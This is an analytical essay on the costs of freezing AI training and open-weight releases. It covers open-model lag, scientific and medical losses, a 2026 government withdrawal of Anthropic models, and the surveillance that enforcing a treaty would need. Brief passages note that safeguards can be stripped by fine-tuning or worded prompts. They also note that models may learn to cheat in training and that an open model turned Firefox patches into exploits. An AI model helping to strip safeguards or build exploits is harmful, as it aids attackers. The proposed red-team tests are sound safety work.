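Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones that a freeze would leave powerful systems in public hands. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The Next Web reported that Mistral, a French company, had released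 the weights of its trillion-weight Large 4 in October.

Other measurements show a wider gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of about 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide. None of these comparisons includes companies' unreleased models.

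The MIRI draft would stop large training runs for both open and closed models, so open models would stay about as far behind closed ones as they were when the freeze began. Under Plan A, companies could keep improving closed models but could not train new open-weight ones after 2030. By 2035, users of open models would be relying on systems at least five years old.

Open-weight releases might stop even without a ban. Scott Alexander points out that the latest open models cost over $100 million to train, and doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also says that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If they are right, users would lose less from a ban on new releases than it seems.

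### Who would miss new releases

Academic researchers use downloaded models partly because the weights stay the same. A company can change or withdraw a closed model halfway through a study, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Under a freeze, researchers would keep the models they already have and could still check old results, but they would lose the chance to look inside newer systems.

Some research needs more than a model's weights. Ai2 (2025), a non-profit AI laboratory, recommends sharing models, data and code together. Without the data, scientists can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it in training. Developers of the most popular open-weight models increasingly keep their data private, so scientists have already lost some of this access.

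Open models are not always the cheapest option for small firms. Moonshot charges $2 per million word fragments of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. A firm that sends a billion fragments a month and gets back 200 million would pay $4,000 for Kimi or GPT-6.1 Sol and $8,000 for Opus.

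Open weights give firms more choices. If the developer of an open model, such as Moonshot, raised its prices, another company could offer the same model. A law firm could also run the model in its own building, without sending clients' documents elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that anyone can build a "harness" for an open model, the software that adapts it to a particular job, while the provider of a closed model will build only a limited number.

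If open releases were frozen, a firm that sorts invoices could use today's models for years, but a firm whose competitors have better closed models would fall behind. The harm also depends heavily on when the freeze happens. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* compares the open model Llama 2, which scored 39.9, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5. A freeze in 2023 would have left small firms with a poor substitute for closed models, while a freeze in December 2026 would leave them with a good substitute, at least at first.

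Safety researchers disagree about how much they need the weights. The AI Futures Project argues that training code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which are "an uninterpretable pile of numbers" for now. A commenter on the project's response to Krier, a critic of Plan A, would rather have the weights, because more of the existing methods for studying a model's internals require only the weights. Another commenter says weights become more important as companies do more reinforcement learning, since researchers can't tell from the code what a model has learned from its own attempts.

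The commenters make a good point about current methods. To check whether a model has learned to cheat, an auditor can test and examine the model directly, whereas the training code may look harmless even if the model cheats. But the weights don't have to be public for auditors to do this. Developers could let approved researchers study closed models in a secure facility, as long as someone other than the developer chose the researchers.

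### The case for stopping releases

People who want to stop releases argue that a developer can release a model later but can never take one back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that users can bypass a released model's safeguards through fine-tuning or carefully worded prompts. Their organisation, the Centre for Future Generations, says thousands of versions without safeguards are already in circulation. A company that offers a closed model can watch for misuse and block a customer, but nobody can do that when a criminal runs a model on their own computer.

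The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for security fixes before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in an October 2026 experiment, the open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases that needed only one click from the victim. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

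That is good evidence that open models can already do serious harm, but it doesn't measure how much of the harm is due to openness. Criminals might get similar help from a closed model by disguising their requests. Firefox's developers could also reduce the danger by delivering updates faster.

Biology may be a stronger reason for caution. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He nonetheless opposes banning open-weight models as a category, and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

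A freeze would prevent harm only from future releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would remain available, so the benefit depends on how much more dangerous the next open models would be. A freeze could do a lot of good if those models would cross an important threshold, such as giving reliable help with biological weapons, but it would come too late if released models have already crossed it.

### The case for continuing them

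In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that open weights let many independent researchers look for faults, and let defenders use models as capable as the attackers'.

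The signatories have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign, sells closed models and would gain if open competitors disappeared.

Recent events support the argument about scrutiny. Anthropic decided which of METR's findings about its research the public could read, but no company can withhold Kimi K3.1 Pro from a researcher who has downloaded it. The claim about defenders is less certain. Firefox's developers could use GLM 5.3 to see which fixes are easiest to exploit and deliver those first, but Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

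Open weights also spread power. When the government banned Claude Fable, a single order affected all its users. That reach is useful if a model is dangerous, but officials could misuse it. In an interview reported in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that open models only partly solve the problem, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Few individuals could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at full speed, for example, though a university or a medium-sized country could.

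Plan A tries to spread power without open weights. Any company with enough chips could use the published algorithms to train a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. It favors this approach over open weights because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one. For example, a training run the size of Kimi K2's takes about 90,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning Ergo on 100 million fragments.

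Alexander is less optimistic about this arrangement and calls the ban on new open-weight models "a genuine cost to freedom". A government could adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish algorithms, which would leave power more concentrated than before.

An American ban on open-weight models would achieve little by itself. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The Chinese government could stop the release of these models much more effectively.

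### Training a model together

If companies stopped releasing weights, volunteers and universities might try to train an open model together. The MIRI draft restricts research on such training, and its cluster limit would apply to their combined chips. Twenty universities each contributing one H100 would exceed the limit of 16 and would have to move the chips to a monitored facility. They could still train a model there, within the FLOP limits and with inspectors watching.

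This rule exists because a secret project could also spread its chips across different sites. But it would be a loss for people who want an alternative to models made by large companies. The draft doesn't appear to forbid releasing the weights of a legally trained model, so reserving time in monitored data centres for public projects would partly make up for that loss.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

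Researchers could measure the danger of open models by giving similar teams the same harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. One team would use an open model without safeguards, another a closed model with monitoring, and a third only a search engine. If the first team did much better than the second, that would support stopping the release of model weights. If the first two did equally well, the closed model's safeguards would be adding little protection.

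Developers are also looking for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which might make open models safer. Independent teams could test such safeguards by trying to restore a model's dangerous abilities with budgets of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. If they failed even at 10^22, any larger attempt would require permission under the MIRI draft, so releasing the model would be much less risky.

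The post-training limit needs its own test. Moonshot could disclose how much computing it used to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, and other developers could post-train older open models with exactly 10^23 FLOP and measure how much they improve. A large improvement would mean the limit is too loose to keep capabilities from advancing, but lowering it would start to affect ordinary fine-tuning.

The harm to science is easier to estimate, because someone could check several hundred recent safety papers for which ones needed the weights, how old the models were, and whether supervised access would have been enough. If most of them used models more than two years old, a short freeze would do little harm. But safety research would start to suffer within months if the important findings came from the newest models and the freeze let companies keep improving their closed models.

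## What other sciences would lose

A cap on training could delay or stop specialised scientific models, such as those that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins. It would also deprive scientists of the better general models that companies would otherwise have built. Most specialised models so far are small enough to avoid the outright ban in the MIRI draft. The loss of future general models could be much larger, but it is harder to estimate.

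### Scientific models against the MIRI limits

Developers rarely publish how many operations a training run took, so most of these figures are estimates based on the size of the model and its data, or on its chips and training time. A figure marked "under" is the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed.

| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
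| MACE-MP-0 (2023) | Simulating materials | Under 3 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structures | 3 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| GenCast (2024) | Weather | Under 10^22 | No oversight |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | About 10^22 | Borderline |
| Pangu-Weather (2023) | Weather | 4 × 10^22 | Approval |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Proteins bound to other molecules | 4 × 10^22 | Approval |
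| Evo 2, small version (2025) | DNA | 10^23 | Approval |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Exemption |
| Evo 2, large version (2025) | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Exemption |

AlphaFold 2 won its lead developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its final training run would have needed no permission, but developing it took many other runs, and the draft counts a large search for the best settings as training. Four runs the size of the final one would together exceed 10^22 FLOP. It is also unclear whether Pangu-Weather would have needed permission, because it consists of four models that each took about 10^22 FLOP to train.

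ESM3 was 7% over the cap, so its developers could have stopped training slightly early and lost almost nothing. Evo 2 would have lost more, because the Arc Institute and its partners trained the large version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and the cap would have allowed 4.2 trillion for a model of that size.

It isn't clear how much that would matter, since bigger models are not always better in biology. ESM3's best-known result, a glowing protein quite unlike any found in nature, came from a version with 7 billion weights, well below the cap. On ProteinGym, a set of tests for predicting how mutations affect proteins, an older model called ESM2 does slightly better with 650 million weights than with 15 billion. But a fixed cap would matter more as biology models use more computing. AlphaFold 3 took about 13 times as much computing as AlphaFold 2 had three years earlier. Another 13-fold increase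 would stay under the cap, but a second would go far beyond it.

### How an exemption would work

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues says research in drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling is "permitted and encouraged". That clause covers research topics, and the limits on training would still apply. A team planning a successor to Evo 2 would need an exemption from the Technical Body. The Director-General could exempt any activity that seemed safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exemption could mean that officials approve a run unless they have a reason not to.

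An exempt project would still have inspectors. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft has officials agree in advance on the small changes a team may make during training. Officials could also pause a whole class of runs if one model showed worrying abilities, so one alarming protein model might stop work on all the others. They would have some reason for caution, since Evo 2's developers trained the model without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants, to make it less useful for designing them.

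The draft leaves unclear whether an exempted team could use methods outside the approved list. The DNA model Evo 2 uses a network design descended from the Stanford work on handling long texts efficiently, which the draft would probably have restricted. A research ban in 2022 might therefore have made such a model more expensive or prevented it.

Since the draft sets no deadline, the delay is a guess. If a team needs m months to build each model and then waits w months for permission to train the next, its pace falls to

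m / (m + w)

of what it was. A team that takes 18 months per model would complete about 6.7 models in ten years without a wait, 5 with a six-month wait and 4 with a year's wait. It could shorten the delay by applying before it had finished designing the model, but the draft requires the full training code and data.

Very few scientific models come near the cap, so officials could examine each one properly. The drafters could also set a deadline and exempt weather models as a class, since nobody could easily pass off satellite and temperature records as general training data. With those two changes, specialised science would probably lose little, at least for the first few years.

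### What general models have done for mathematics

Even if a ban exempted scientific models, mathematics would lose the general models that have recently transformed it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In October OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

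djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025 the headline achievement had been a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

If large-scale training had stopped in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published their draft, many of these results would probably have come later or not at all. But the models of that time might still have solved some of the problems with more computing power or better instructions. Progress on less famous problems was already speeding up. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on a public list of Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were years old.

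Famous problems are a poor measure of practical benefit. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use widely in signal processing, but the gain is too small to matter on real computers. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them. Mathematics has usually become useful this way, often decades later, so the harm a freeze does to other sciences might not show for a long time.

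### What frozen models could still do

The MIRI draft would let people keep running the models that exist when the treaty begins, and these could go on producing results cheaply. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, giving the model another 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million. These could be untried problems from statistics, physics or engineering.

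How long this would last depends on why the model failed on the other 3,628 problems. Two hypothetical cases fit the October result equally well. In one, the model has a 9.3% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. In the other, it has a 90% chance on 400 easy problems and a 0.33% chance on 3,600 hard ones.

| Attempt | Solutions if all problems are equally hard | Solutions if 400 are easy |
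|---|---|---|
| First | 372 | 372 |
| Second | 337 | 48 |
| Third | 306 | 16 |

In the first case, a frozen model would keep producing results for years. In the second, it would soon run out of problems it could solve, and progress would depend on new questions and on people who could split hard problems into easier ones.

Scientists could also find better ways to use a frozen model. The draft's list of restricted frontier methods leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a model's weights. But its commentary proposes restricting new inference algorithms if they make AI more capable, so a program that helps a model check its own proofs might be either allowed or restricted.

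The models most useful to science are also the ones scientists are most likely to lose. Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control inference once AI could do much of AI research, because better algorithms could make up for missing chips. A model that can prove hard theorems may well be able to find such algorithms. Mathematicians could then lose the model they already had as well as its successor.

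### Medicine

A freeze would affect medicine more slowly than mathematics, because a proof is finished once someone has checked it, but a newly discovered drug still needs trials. Approved drugs take about ten years on average to get from their first trial in people to approval, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials are never approved. Most drugs that will be approved before the mid-2030s are therefore already in trials or close to them, so a freeze at the end of 2026 could have little effect on their discovery. The losses would come later, which matters if the freeze lasts for decades.

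Testing rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, in people has taken longer than designing it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months. Trials in patients and healthy volunteers have since taken more than four years. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity while those on a placebo lost some, but the drug still has to pass a large final-stage trial.

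Faster discovery therefore helps less than it seems to. If AI cut two years from the search for a drug, patients would get it two years sooner, but hospitals could still run only as many trials as before. Choosing better drugs would help far more. If companies can test 100 new drugs a year and eight eventually win approval, raising the success rate to 16% would give patients twice as many new medicines from the same number of trials. So the slowness of trials only partly answers the worry that a ban would hold back medicine, because AI that predicted failures would make each trial more likely to succeed.

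There is little evidence yet that AI does this. Researchers at the consultancy BCG counted 24 drugs found with AI that had completed the first phase of trials by the end of 2023, and 21 had succeeded, which is better than usual. The first phase mainly tests safety. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is about the normal rate, though ten drugs are too few to show much.

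It is also unclear whether medicine needs ever better general models. Most drug-discovery systems are specialised, and existing general models can be adapted. In 2025 researchers at Google and Yale further trained Gemma 2, an open-weight language model, on about a billion tokens of text and gene-activity data. The resulting model, C2S-Scale, predicted that a drug would make some tumours more visible to the immune system, and laboratory experiments on human cells supported the prediction. One pass through that data takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would allow the adaptation without oversight. Training Gemma 2 itself took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's cap.

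ITIF says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, which is plausible, but neither ITIF nor supporters of a ban estimate how many a ban would delay.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly forced two of the most capable AI models out of use. The episode gives some idea of what happens when people lose an AI system they rely on.

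At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

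Anthropic said it had deployed Fable, a public product, to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos was available to only about 150 vetted organisations in 15 countries, according to de Boer's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’*. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message in Willison's log recommended Opus 4.8. MeriTalk reported that some users got Mythos back under an arrangement announced on 27 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

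Security researchers objected most loudly. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best tools from people who repair software while attackers could use similar ones. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, examined the unpublished Amazon research that apparently prompted the order and said it only showed Fable helping to fix code with known flaws. EFF, a digital-rights group, made a similar case for defenders.

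The order may also have changed what users are willing to depend on. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank as writing, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute expected the move to help open models, which no government can withdraw. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory planning a five-year study. OpenAI's users faced a milder restriction. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

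The facts about access are well documented, but the claims about harm are not:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| All customers lost both models | Anthropic's announcements, plus Willison's log for Fable |
| Fable's safeguards had a dangerous gap | A government letter without specifics and a verbal account, according to Anthropic |
| Other models could do the same thing | Anthropic's own tests, which named eight |
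| Defenders became weaker | The judgement of security experts, without a count of missed flaws |
| Scientists lost research time | No published measurement |

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the reported trick amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its later announcement (Anthropic, 2026) lists older Claude models, two OpenAI models and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 as able to reproduce the demonstration. Outsiders could check that claim if they had the original report. If it is true, the order did little for security, but defenders also had substitutes for that particular task.

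Most users lost Fable 5's advantage over the next best model for less than three weeks. This probably understates the harm of a long withdrawal, since people can postpone work for three weeks but not for ten years. It may overstate the harm per week, because nobody had time to prepare. When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, and some users complained that the model now refused basic questions about biology.

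The MIRI draft would normally keep people from getting a better model, which is less disruptive than withdrawing one in this way and also harder to notice. The episode is a closer guide to what might happen if governments extended a treaty to inference. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, because the company could not tell them apart. An exemption for scientists could fail similarly if providers couldn't quickly verify who was a scientist.

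### Are specialised and existing systems enough?

Supporters of a ban reply that most of the benefits come from systems it would leave alone. This is largely true for weather and protein structures, because the leading models are small and specialised, and it is a reasonable guess for medicine over the next decade. The argument is much weaker for mathematics, where nearly all the recent gains came from new general models. Mathematics may have benefited first because computers can check the answers, and other fields may follow.

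Researchers could test the reply by giving OpenAI's 372 problems to the best models of November 2025, without internet access. Ten attempts at each problem would cost roughly $370,000 to $3.7 million at the October rates. If the older models solved most of the problems, scientists could get much more from frozen systems than they have so far. If they solved hardly any, mathematics would probably lose a lot with each year of a freeze. Repeating the October attempts with the same model would show how quickly it stops producing new results.

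Biologists could run a similar test on specialised models, because ESM3 and Evo 2 both come in several sizes. Laboratories could use each version to design proteins or DNA sequences for the same tasks, then make and test the designs without knowing which version had produced them. If versions trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did as well as the largest ones, the exemptions would hardly matter.

The June withdrawal also left usable data. Companies that host code could count the security flaws repaired before, during and after the outage, and compare teams that relied on Fable with teams that used other models. Anthropic could help by identifying heavy users who agreed to take part.

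How much medicine would lose will take the longest to determine. Companies would have to record which tools they used to choose each drug, including whether a general model contributed. If drugs normally pass the second phase of trials 30% of the time and AI raised that to 40%, researchers would need results from about 170 AI-chosen drugs to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and by the end of 2023 they had results from ten.

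## Surveillance and civil liberties under enforcement

An exemption for medical or climate research would protect a project, but officials could still question its scientists. The MIRI draft relies on monitoring people as well as chips, because a researcher can work on a forbidden algorithm without a large cluster. How intrusive this monitoring became would depend mainly on how many people could do the forbidden work and how much hardware they needed.

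### Whom the MIRI draft would watch

The draft lists three possible ways to check on researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in related fields. A researcher's own government could supervise these interviews to prevent misconduct. Governments could also track where these people work, and auditors from the two countries could work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether researchers may refuse to answer, or when the tracking stops.

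Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher suggests that they intercept communications, look for payments for rented chips and talk to people close to the researchers. The paper's 28 measures also include searches of homes and computers, lie detectors, monitoring software on work devices, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project. Scher expects some of these ideas to prove undesirable and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression.

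The draft gives informants strong protection on paper. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting violations, forbids retaliation against them or their families, and offers them asylum. It makes cash rewards optional because a country might see them as payment for betraying it. Scher's later paper supports them more strongly, and cites an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties collected.

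The draft contradicts itself about informants' names. One clause requires the Technical Body to protect them, and another requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Read literally, the second clause would require it to send a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese data centre to the Chinese government. An explicit exception for informants would fix this.

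Governments could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, because the Council decides by consensus.

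### How the number of people grows

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and relevant hardware companies employ roughly a million. Several million to tens of millions of people have basic AI skills.

The table assumes that two officials each spend two days on every interview, including preparation, and work 220 days a year. It also assumes that 0.1% of each group breaks the ban, in line with Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a ban would deter 99.9% of people. To have a 90% chance of catching all n offenders, the authorities would have to catch each one with probability

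0.9^(1/n)

| Group | Size | Officials needed for yearly interviews | Offenders (n) | Required chance of catching each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 90 | 5 | 97.9% |
| Conference attendees | 70,000 | 1,300 | 70 | 99.85% |
| Hardware company employees | 1 million | 18,000 | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 180,000 | 10,000 | 99.999% |

Most offenders would never discover anything dangerous, so the last column overstates what the authorities need. But they wouldn't know beforehand which offenders mattered.

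Weak tests would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 conference attendees were offenders, and officials gave all the attendees a lie-detector test that catches 80% of offenders and flags 16% of innocent people. The test would catch 56 offenders and flag about 11,200 innocent people, or 200 for each offender caught.

The row of the table that applies depends on how much hardware a project needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half the innovations behind two leading models. Eight H100s is half the MIRI cluster limit, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small, so officials would have to watch the people who might use them. Researchers usually need more chips to confirm that an idea works at large scale, which would make some projects easier to detect.

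The MIRI Technical Governance Team argued in December 2025 that the computing needed to match an existing model might be falling 60-fold a year, not threefold. At that rate, after nine months, less than one H100 would be enough to match a model that had needed 16. Unless a research ban slowed this progress, the authorities would soon have far more people to watch.

Automated research could shift monitoring from scientists to everyone who uses AI. Scher proposes software that checks users' prompts and a model's answers for forbidden research, and notes that watching AI systems raises fewer legal objections than watching people. But prompts contain people's private thoughts and business plans. If a service handled a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, human reviewers would have to read 10,000 innocent messages every day.

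### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the extreme version of this reasoning. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries.

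Bostrom thinks that if people could make a nuclear weapon from materials such as glass and batteries, more than one person in a million might use it whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. Governments could not take glass and batteries from everybody, and censorship would fail once people knew the method or rediscovered it. The remaining option is what he calls preventive policing, watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it.

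Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. AI would examine the recordings and alert an officer to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost under 1% of world economic output. He also imagines that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

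He adds that governments could not build such a system overnight, so they might have to prepare it before they knew they needed it. But he acknowledges that even an unused system makes oppression more likely. He reaches no overall verdict. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

While training advanced AI requires thousands of specialised chips, enforcing a ban would not require mass surveillance. It might if anyone could train a dangerous model on a laptop. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that watching thousands of researchers now would avoid having to watch billions of people later. Critics can answer that monitoring researchers would create the agencies, laws and tools for monitoring everyone else.

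### Searches, interviews and the right to associate

The US Constitution would limit these powers, and a treaty could not override it. Police normally need a judge's warrant to search a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents had scanned a house from the street with a heat camera to look for marijuana lamps, and the Supreme Court held that this counted as a search. Agents looking for hidden chips would also want to scan for heat, since 16 H100s turn about 11 kilowatts of electricity into heat.

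Electricity records might be easier to get. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that a city searched homes when it collected smart-meter readings every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes. A government that used the readings to find illegal chips would lose that defence. It would also pick up many electric cars, which can draw as much power while charging as the chips do.

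Businesses have less protection from searches than homes do. Inspectors may enter a business in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant if the law limits when, where and how they search. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Large AI data centres might qualify if Congress regulated them heavily, but a small animation studio probably would not.

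American officials also need a warrant for a chemical-weapons inspection if the owner refuses entry, a condition the Senate set when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. For a challenge inspection, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to suspect a violation at that site. The same rule would protect owners under an AI treaty, but if a judge refused a warrant, the United States would breach its 24-hour deadline.

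Officials would need a legal power such as a subpoena to force a researcher to talk, but the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, unless prosecutors are barred from using those answers. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this right does not cover fear of prosecution abroad. A researcher might therefore have to give answers that a Chinese court could use. The Court left open the possibility of an exception if the United States gathers evidence so that another country can prosecute a crime they both recognise. Joint interviews under a treaty could come close to meeting that condition.

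In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to associate protected the NAACP from having to give Alabama its membership list. People could bring a similar case against a compulsory register of AI meetings, though the government would argue that preventing extinction justified it. Secret monitoring is harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court rejected a lawsuit over the Army's surveillance of political activity because the plaintiffs showed only that it discouraged them from political activity, not that it had caused them specific harm.

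Rights outside the United States vary widely. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a major arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because US surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. Sending interview notes about a French researcher to the US and Chinese governments would raise the same objection, unless governments relied on national security exceptions.

China's constitution promises privacy of correspondence, but Chinese courts do not overturn laws on constitutional grounds. A 2017 law requires citizens to support intelligence work. If inspectors interviewed a Chinese scientist with a Chinese official in the room, the scientist would be unlikely to reveal a secret state project, so supervision meant to protect the scientist could make the interview useless. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq before the 2003 war, when few scientists agreed to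 speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder present.

### Watching facilities and watching people

Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect private businesses continuously. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. These are good precedents for inspecting data centres but much weaker ones for monitoring researchers.

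| Target | What inspectors check | Where | When monitoring ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | Equipment, fuel and operations | At the plant | After it closes and the fuel is gone |
| Chemical weapons factory | Chemicals and equipment | At the factory | After verified destruction |
| Slaughterhouse | Animals, meat and hygiene | At the slaughterhouse | When slaughter stops |
| AI researcher under the MIRI draft | Work, employment and possibly contacts | Potentially anywhere | No date given |

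Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of a chip factory ends once the factory closes under supervision. The draft has no such rule for a researcher who becomes a schoolteacher, because people can't give up their knowledge.

An official looking for forbidden research might need to know whom researchers meet in the evening, since colleagues can exchange an important idea over dinner. A meat inspector doesn't need to know this about a butcher. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, but only to check the site. The convention offers little evidence of how intrusive challenge inspections would be, because no country has ever used one.

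### Is chip regulation ordinary regulation?

In July 2026 Scott Alexander defended Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He argues that a regulation can do harm directly, by restricting a product, or indirectly, through how governments enforce it. For example, the American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and helped create violent drug cartels. Most industrial rules have no such effects. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as food and medicine producers do, and nobody would search home computers. Alexander guesses that regulation of the chip industry would go from about average to stricter than in 95% of American industries.

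He adds that people already accept more intrusive rules. Banks monitor ordinary payments. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed customer checks on some chip sales, with little public protest. Before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report his ChatGPT conversations to the police. Plan A would protect users' privacy better in this respect, because it asks companies not to keep consumer conversations.

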